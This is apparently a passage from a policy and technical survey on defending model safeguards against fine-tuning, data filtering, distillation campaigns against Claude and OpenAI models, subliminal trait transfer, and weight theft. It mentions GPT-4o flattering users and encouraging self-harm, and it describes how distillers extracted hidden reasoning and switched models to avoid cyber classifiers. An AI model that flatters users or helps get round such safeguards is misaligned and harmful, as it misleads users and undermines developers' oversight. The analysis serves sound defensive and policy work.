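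$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and 𝔼 is the average over attacks drawn from a set 𝒜. The penalty L_TR is high when the attacked model can still predict harmful text confidently. The penalty L_retain is high when, before any attack, the model does badly on useful text or processes it differently from the original model. The two λ values set how much each penalty counts.

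The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, which tries to erase harmful knowledge. In each round of training that follows, the developer runs several short attacks on copies of the current weights, measures how well each attacked copy handles the harmful material, and adjusts the current weights so that the same attacks would work less well. To protect against dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds with 64-step attacks.

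When the model was rewarded for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to spoil only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the model for being uncertain under attack, by spreading its predictions over many possible words, worked better.

They tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, and guessing would give 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

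| | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions, before attack | 70.5 | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| Biosecurity questions, average after attack | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 |
| General knowledge with the biosecurity defence | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| Cybersecurity questions, before attack | 46.4 | 29.5 | 23.6 |
| Cybersecurity questions, average after attack | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 |
| General knowledge with the cybersecurity defence | 68.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 |

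After fine-tuning attacks, TAR kept most of its effect on biosecurity, while RMU lost nearly all of its effect. But the model protected with TAR scored 12.6 percentage points lower on general knowledge, a loss few developers would accept in a product. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. Attempts to get harmful answers from the attacked model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

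Defences have fared worse in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 training settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted only attacks that left the model's general ability largely intact. Every model, including five with published defences, reached at least 0.74 out of 1 on their scale of harmful compliance. They then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

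These tests measured refusals, where TAR was already weakest, so they do not directly overturn its results on knowledge. But Casper and colleagues reviewed a wider set of outside tests and found that the best defences held for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, while developers of such defences had often reported thousands of steps.

Some of these defences may be more useful on hosted services. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the data. Against this attack, a defence called Booster lowered the harmful score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. A developer that screens uploaded data and limits the length of training could restrict customers to attacks about this weak, but it cannot restrict someone who has the weights.

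### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Safety training may leave knowledge in the weights, so a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens.

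The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. In the full two-stage design, a small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

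The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder type of question about biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material they had filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it had undone circuit breaking.

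The computing for such an attack is still cheap. A full run took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, or roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect the data to be the main obstacle, since a real attacker would have to collect accurate and truly dangerous documents. That argument is weaker for software attacks, because competition challenges and their solutions are public. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking at all, given how much it overlaps with defensive security.

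Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A person who can already find the right paper may gain little from such a model. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has properly tested whether a model with no background in a subject can search for and combine sources as well as a model that has it.

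Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology performance.

Two studies from late 2026 had conflicting results on whether filtering becomes more durable as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the data made the models worse only at tasks involving viruses, and recovering the lost ability took more resources in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found no such increase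 in language models. They filtered out medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their smallest model needed 130,000 tokens and their largest, with about a billion parameters, needed 100,000.

Glarou and Jaggi got better results by using the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting this medical text. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only about 0.01% of what it had trained on. Its general performance changed little. These token counts are not comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, because the subjects, model sizes and tests differed.

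*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. A jailbreak of the filtered model could not unlock knowledge the model had never learned, unlike a jailbreak of Fable, which shares its weights with Mythos. However, the developer would have to pay to train two models.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

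A *downstream developer* is anyone who modifies or builds on a model that another organisation made. They can raise the risk, intentionally or not, by weakening the model's safeguards or improving its abilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that responsibility is hard to assign because the downstream developer may know too little about the original model to judge what a change will do, and the original developer cannot foresee every change others will make.

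The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it works. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one in the most capable class, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

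This threshold covers major retraining but not the removal of safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used about 300 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion on which the model had been trained. They would have needed about 600 times as much fine-tuning to reach the one-third threshold. Qi and colleagues' 10 examples would fall far below it for any model. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects very few downstream developers to fall under the rules.

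A lower threshold would cover many harmless businesses, since computing power is a poor measure of what a change does to a model. Williams and colleagues compare three policies: regulating downstream developers directly, requiring original developers to reduce the risk from later changes, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They recommend starting with guidance for both groups and including duties on later changes in any rules for original developers. They say governments should add targeted rules for downstream developers if those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

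The original developer can meet such duties fairly easily on a hosted service, where it can refuse a training job. For open weights, it has to act before release by filtering data or testing the worst case as OpenAI did. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers may already be liable under American law if they fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that releasing a model others can easily use to cause serious harm could count as such a failure.

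Lawmakers can also define responsibility by the purpose of a modification. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill from 2025 that makes it an offence to optimise an AI model for creating child sexual abuse material. Such an offence applies however little computing power the modifier used, but police still have to find out who modified the model.

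## How a model's outputs can train another model

A developer that can't download or fine-tune a rival's model can still send it many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission and on a very large scale.

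### How distillation works

The stronger model is the *teacher* and the weaker one is the *student*. The developer chooses prompts that cover what the student should learn, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and usually discards the refusals and obvious mistakes. It then fine-tunes the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

Let x be a prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of the teacher's answer. The teacher gives each possible next token a probability p, and the student, with weights θ, gives it a probability q. Training on sampled text lowers the loss

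$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t}\log q_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where 𝔼 is an average and y_{<t} is the answer up to that point. The loss is high when the student gives a low probability to the token the teacher produced. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, popularised training on the teacher's probabilities instead. For a language model, the loss is then

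$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher gives "check" a 70% probability of being the next word, "limit" 20% and "remove" 10%. A sampled answer shows the student only one of these words, while the full probabilities show it how likely all three are. The student learns more per answer from the full probabilities when the number of samples is limited. With unlimited samples, the training losses for the two methods would differ only by a constant and lead to the same student.

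A hosted service usually returns only text, though some services also return the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Returning the probability of every token in the vocabulary could mean sending more than 100,000 numbers for each token of an answer. Few customers need the full set, and it would make the model easier to copy.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that "distillation" now also covers using the stronger model, the teacher, as a judge. The student model writes its own answers, and the teacher grades them for reinforcement learning. The student never copies the teacher's wording, so a search for copied phrases would not reveal this kind of training.

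### What a collection campaign costs

One million answers of 2,000 tokens each contain two billion tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Anthropic says Alibaba targeted, had a list price of $25 per million output tokens, so the answers would cost $50,000. The prompts would cost extra, and agent tasks can run much longer than 2,000 tokens.

At the same length and price, the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, with 151 million exchanges, would cost about $7.6 million. The actual cost may have been lower, since Anthropic describes accounts that used stolen cards and API keys. By comparison, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A distiller avoids only part of such spending, because it still has to build a student model good enough to learn from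 the answers.

### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described

In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect its models' outputs automatically, and linked accounts to them (The News). OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting round its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) described further activity by these companies and four others. The table gives Anthropic's counts.

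| Company | Period | Exchanges | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
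| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, grading and cleaning of training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions and conversations to train on |

SenseTime, the seventh company in the September report, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US senators. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. These figures overlap with the count in the table, so the two cannot be added.

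Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the companies mostly reached it through resellers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

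Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, payment methods, and the timing and metadata of requests. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such evidence could identify a customer, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders have to rely on its reading of them.

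On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported attempts since early July to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working a model does before its final answer. The operators got the models to reproduce this reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) pointed out.

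The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, a former head of SenseTime's research institute called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

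### How governments responded

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would allow sanctions. In a 23 April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to Fudan University's analysis, he proposed exploring ways to hold them accountable but accepted legitimate distillation as an essential part of the AI ecosystem. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at that point, and Osmonbekov (2026) reported that they still did not in late June.

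Kratsios accused Moonshot by name in July, after it released Kimi K3. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained the model on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

The government made its most detailed accusation in September, when *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They advised American developers to detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence.

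Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after both, so the claim could only apply to later versions. The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than a month in total when Kimi K3 appeared, which was enough time to collect answers for a last stage of training but not to base the whole model on them.

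China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. American companies do use it. Sokhansanj recalls that Elon Musk acknowledged in court testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Beijing had also made the reverse accusation in July, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

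### Defences and what they cost honest users

A single distillation request can look like ordinary work, so developers look for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one skill. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with unrelated ones. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against a network like this, so Anthropic tries to trace the activity to an organisation and close all its accounts together. Even so, after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

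Honest customers can show the same patterns. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, as a start-up also does on the day it launches a product. A researcher who tests a model on thousands of similar questions looks even more like a distiller. Anthropic may ask suspicious accounts to prove their identity and bans those that do not, so users who cannot or will not show documents lose access.

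Rate limits work badly against a customer with thousands of accounts. Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests came through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges through just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. A limit of 50 requests per account per day would have forced Alibaba to find about 60,000 accounts to match that volume, but would not have affected Moonshot's relay. It would also stop many programmers early in the workday, since a coding agent can send dozens of requests for one task.

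Developers can make a model's answers less useful for training by hiding its reasoning or showing only a summary. This seems to matter to distillers, who have put a lot of work into getting round it in their campaigns. One company sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning. This restriction gives honest developers less freedom to rearrange conversations in their own products. Users who see only a summary find it harder to tell where an answer went wrong, and safety researchers, many of whom check written reasoning for signs of deception, have less material to study.

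Altering the answers to suspected distillers would harm honest users more. Someone flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, and could not appeal. Anthropic faced this objection in June over Fable 5's hidden limits on help with AI development, and then made the limits visible.

Safeguards built for another purpose can also hinder distillation. Zhipu tried to distill cybersecurity skills from Fable 5, but the model's cyber classifiers spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The classifiers protected Fable, but Zhipu could still collect cyber training data from other models.

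A *watermark* is a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. The traces were detectable with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A watermark could therefore give outsiders evidence they currently lack that one model was trained on another's outputs. It does not prevent the training, however, and rewording the answers first weakens it. Because chatbot answers are common on the web, a faint trace might also come from training on ordinary web pages. Watermarking also slightly constrains the wording of the answers honest users receive.

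*Contract terms* mainly deter people who intend to obey them, such as university researchers and American start-ups. Sokhansanj argues that existing law gives developers little protection beyond the contract. Copyright generally does not cover an AI system's answers, and they are hard to call trade secrets when anyone with an account can get them. Breaking terms of service does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but using false identities to regain access after a ban might. War on the Rocks similarly argues for prosecuting fake-account schemes under that act and the wire fraud laws. Winning such a case against a company in China would still be difficult.

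Sokhansanj thought in July that the trade secret argument would be stronger if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had done so. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI described campaigns that extracted it.

When one developer bans a network of accounts, its operators can move to another developer. Anthropic now shares technical warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking competition law, so Sokhansanj proposes a narrow legal protection for these exchanges. One company's mistake could lead several others to refuse an honest customer.

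### What the student learns

Early tests suggested that student models mostly learned a confident, well-organised style rather than facts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students improved little on tests of factual knowledge and coding unless the training data closely covered that kind of task.

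Training on another model's written reasoning can make a smaller model better at solving problems. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model, most of which included worked reasoning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on a hard American school mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. Competition problems have definite answers, so style cannot account for the 25-point difference. This also explains why the campaigns of 2026 targeted hidden reasoning. DeepSeek added that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

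Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. Its explanation is that better general reasoning improves performance on almost every task. That is plausible for a student model that already knows the subject but reasons poorly about it, but less so for one that has never seen the relevant facts, like the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's September report gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

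Anthropic also warns that its safeguards do not transfer to student models. This is true of filters, monitoring and account checks, which are not part of the answers a student is trained on. Trained behaviour can transfer to some extent. For example, Gudibande and colleagues' student models became less toxic as they learned to copy ChatGPT. But a distiller who doesn't want refusals can delete them from the training data.

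### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not reveal everything a student model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number list and fine-tuned another copy on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and over 60% of the time afterwards.

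The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher they had trained to write insecure code, which had made it give harmful advice on other subjects too. They also deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

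The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers were probably not carrying a hidden message that any reader could decode. A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose a small change δ to the weights gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs on some input then differ from the original model's by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student starts from the same original weights and takes a small step of size η to reduce its squared error against those outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

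$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The overlap cannot be negative for any input, so training the student to copy the teacher's number lists tends to move the student's weights in the direction that produced the teacher's love of owls. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its J is different and the overlap can be negative.

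An ability can pass this way too, at least in a small network. Cloud and colleagues used images of random noise to train a student network to match a digit-recognising teacher's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits. The student then recognised over half of a set of handwritten digits. Nobody has shown that detailed knowledge, such as how to attack a particular program, passes between large language models through unrelated text.

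Qwen and Claude do not share a base model, so these results give little reason to expect hidden traits to pass from Claude to Qwen. They matter more to a company that distils its own models, or to someone who uses a tampered copy of an open-weight model to write training data for a clean copy. Screening that data for harmful content could miss the traits that the student model picks up.

### How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

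CNAS (2026) argues that each new American model that Chinese developers distil gives them lasting gains, and the US agencies consider distillation central to those companies' work. Both rely heavily on the size of the distillation campaigns, but the number of exchanges measures how much a company collected rather than how much its model improved. Alibaba and Zhipu also used Claude to write code and build training tools, so some of that traffic helped their engineers without directly training a model.

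Sokhansanj points to DeepSeek, which had only 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February count but was among China's strongest developers. This objection is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. It still applies to the models DeepSeek had released by February, unless the company collected many more exchanges from other developers or bought transcripts.

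Interconnected suggested that independent Chinese companies distil because they lack data, while those inside large technology groups can use data from their sister businesses and have less need to distil. But Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of those groups, of the largest distillation campaign of all. A leading model's answers may be useful even to a company with plenty of its own data.

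In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers saw no evidence of distillation in Kimi K3 and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Anthropic had not yet published its account of Moonshot's relay. Moonshot could have both designed a better model and trained it on a rival's answers. IAPS, which favours government action, accepts that a teacher model's answers do not always improve a student model. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

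Both the accusers and the accused have interests in this dispute. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. China's government wants to show that its companies can succeed without American help. Several American companies and agencies have reported campaigns, so large-scale collection probably took place. They have published much less about its effect on the finished models.

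Sokhansanj wants CAISI to measure how much training on a leading model's answers adds to another model's dangerous capabilities. CAISI could train two copies of an open-weight model, one on the leading model's answers and one on the same amount of good data from other sources, and compare their scores on dangerous tasks. A large gap would justify stricter measures against collecting the answers. If the gap were small, blocking their collection would do little to keep those capabilities from spreading.

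## Released and stolen model weights

A company that obtains the weights of a rival's model gets the whole model and can run it the same day if it has the hardware. Distillation would give the company only as much as its student model learns. The developer loses control over a copy of its model whether it published the weights or somebody stole them.

### What the developer can no longer do

Someone who runs a downloaded model sends requests to their own machine, so the developer has no logs to search for misuse. The developer can count downloads from its official page, but downloads are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. One download may go to a student who never runs the model, and another to a company that serves it to thousands of customers.

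Rate limits also disappear, so only hardware limits how much a user can generate. A machine that produces 1,000 tokens a second across parallel requests generates over 86 million tokens a day, and its owner can add a second machine without anyone's permission.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without an account, so the developer can't cut off access by closing one. The developer can still restrict use through the licence, but this is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

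Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can decline its updates. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have rolled back. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but someone who relies on the flaw will keep the old file.

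The developer's safety tests also become less informative over time. Toh and Jain point out that a developer tests one model, while people later use versions that others have fine-tuned, merged, compressed or built into agents. Nobody has to test those versions before sharing them.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once other people have downloaded its weights. Deleting the weights from a hosting site stops new downloads from that page, but existing copies still work. If 10,000 people have downloaded the file and 99% of them delete it on request, the other 100 can each upload it somewhere else. Newcomers can check that an unofficial copy is genuine by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, with the original's. A site that uses the same fingerprint to block the file will miss modified versions, because any change to the weights changes the code. Deletion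 still makes the model harder to find, which may put off casual users.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs suitable hardware to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take 18 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who can download Kimi K3 therefore have to rent machines or use a company that hosts it.

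### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

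Meta sent takedown notices, including one against a download tool on the code-sharing site GitHub. By then the files were on too many computers for the notices to stop them spreading. In the second week of March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk of a leak. The following month Meta released the next version, Llama 2, on terms that allowed most companies to use it.

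A single approved recipient could leak LLaMA's files without anyone breaking into Meta's systems. LLaMA was a weak model by later standards, so its leak is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how much harm a leak can do.

### How thieves could take weights, and how developers guard them

An intruder can get the weights by breaking into the developer's network or using an employee's stolen login. An employee can copy the files for money or under pressure from a government. Attackers can also go through a supplier, such as a cloud company or the maker of a software component, or get physical access to the machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack. The developer may not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

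The simplest defence against theft is to reduce the number of people and machines that can read the weights. Most staff need to use a model rather than copy it, so a developer can give them an interface that returns only answers. The developer can also require a second person to approve any direct access to the weights, so that an employee who wants to steal them needs an accomplice.

Protected hardware guards the weights against people who control the machine. In *confidential computing*, the weights stay encrypted in storage, and the processor decrypts them only inside a sealed area and only for a program the developer has approved. An administrator who copies the machine's memory gets unreadable data. The protection fails if the chip has an exploitable flaw or the approved program can output the weights.

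Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the files are large. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. With a cap of 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice it. The capped connection could still carry 250 text answers a second, at about 5 kilobytes each. A thief could get round the cap by compressing the weights, using several connections at once or carrying out a disk.

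Nevo and colleagues grouped such measures into five security levels, defined by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
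| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These estimates are from 2024, before any model could find flaws in every major operating system. Ten criminals with a model like Mythos Preview could probably attempt more than ten criminals could in 2024, so a developer may need stronger defences to maintain the same level of security.

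Leading developers have generally aimed below the top of this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 security standard, which has more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. The standard covers theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not by the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that single out Anthropic. This is close to SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year recommended about SL2 for models that could greatly help cyberattackers, and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Those were targets for future models and did not show what security the company had achieved.

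Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited this judgement and gave SL5 as an example of a safeguard that a company might be unable to provide alone. Outsiders can do little to check developers' statements about security, because publishing the details would help attackers.

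### Counting the risk that one release adds

A developer considering publishing weights has to estimate how much harm the release could add. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used this measure in the federal government's main study of open weights in July 2024. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" and should keep watching for unacceptable risks.

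The measure keeps a developer from taking the blame for something anyone could already do. But it can go wrong over a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues warned when they studied gpt-oss. In an example with invented numbers, an attack takes five steps, and the best existing open model has a 60% chance of completing each one. A new release raises this chance by two percentage points, to 62%, and each of the next ten releases adds two more.

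| Open models available | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model only | 60% | 7.8% |
| After the first release | 62% | 9.2% |
| After five more | 72% | 19.3% |
| After all ten more | 82% | 37.1% |

The first release adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a complete attack, and the last adds the most, 4.3 points. If every developer compared its model with the best one already available and withheld it only if it added more than five points, all eleven would publish. Together, the releases would make a complete attack almost five times as likely.

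A government could instead measure every release against the original model. If it allowed a total increase of ten points, it would stop the sixth release. The sixth developer could fairly object that withholding its model would prevent an increase of only 2.5 points, or none if a competitor abroad published an equivalent model a week later. Both calculations are correct. A developer deciding alone needs to know the effect of withholding its own model, but a government that can bind many developers also needs to know the effect of all of them withholding theirs.

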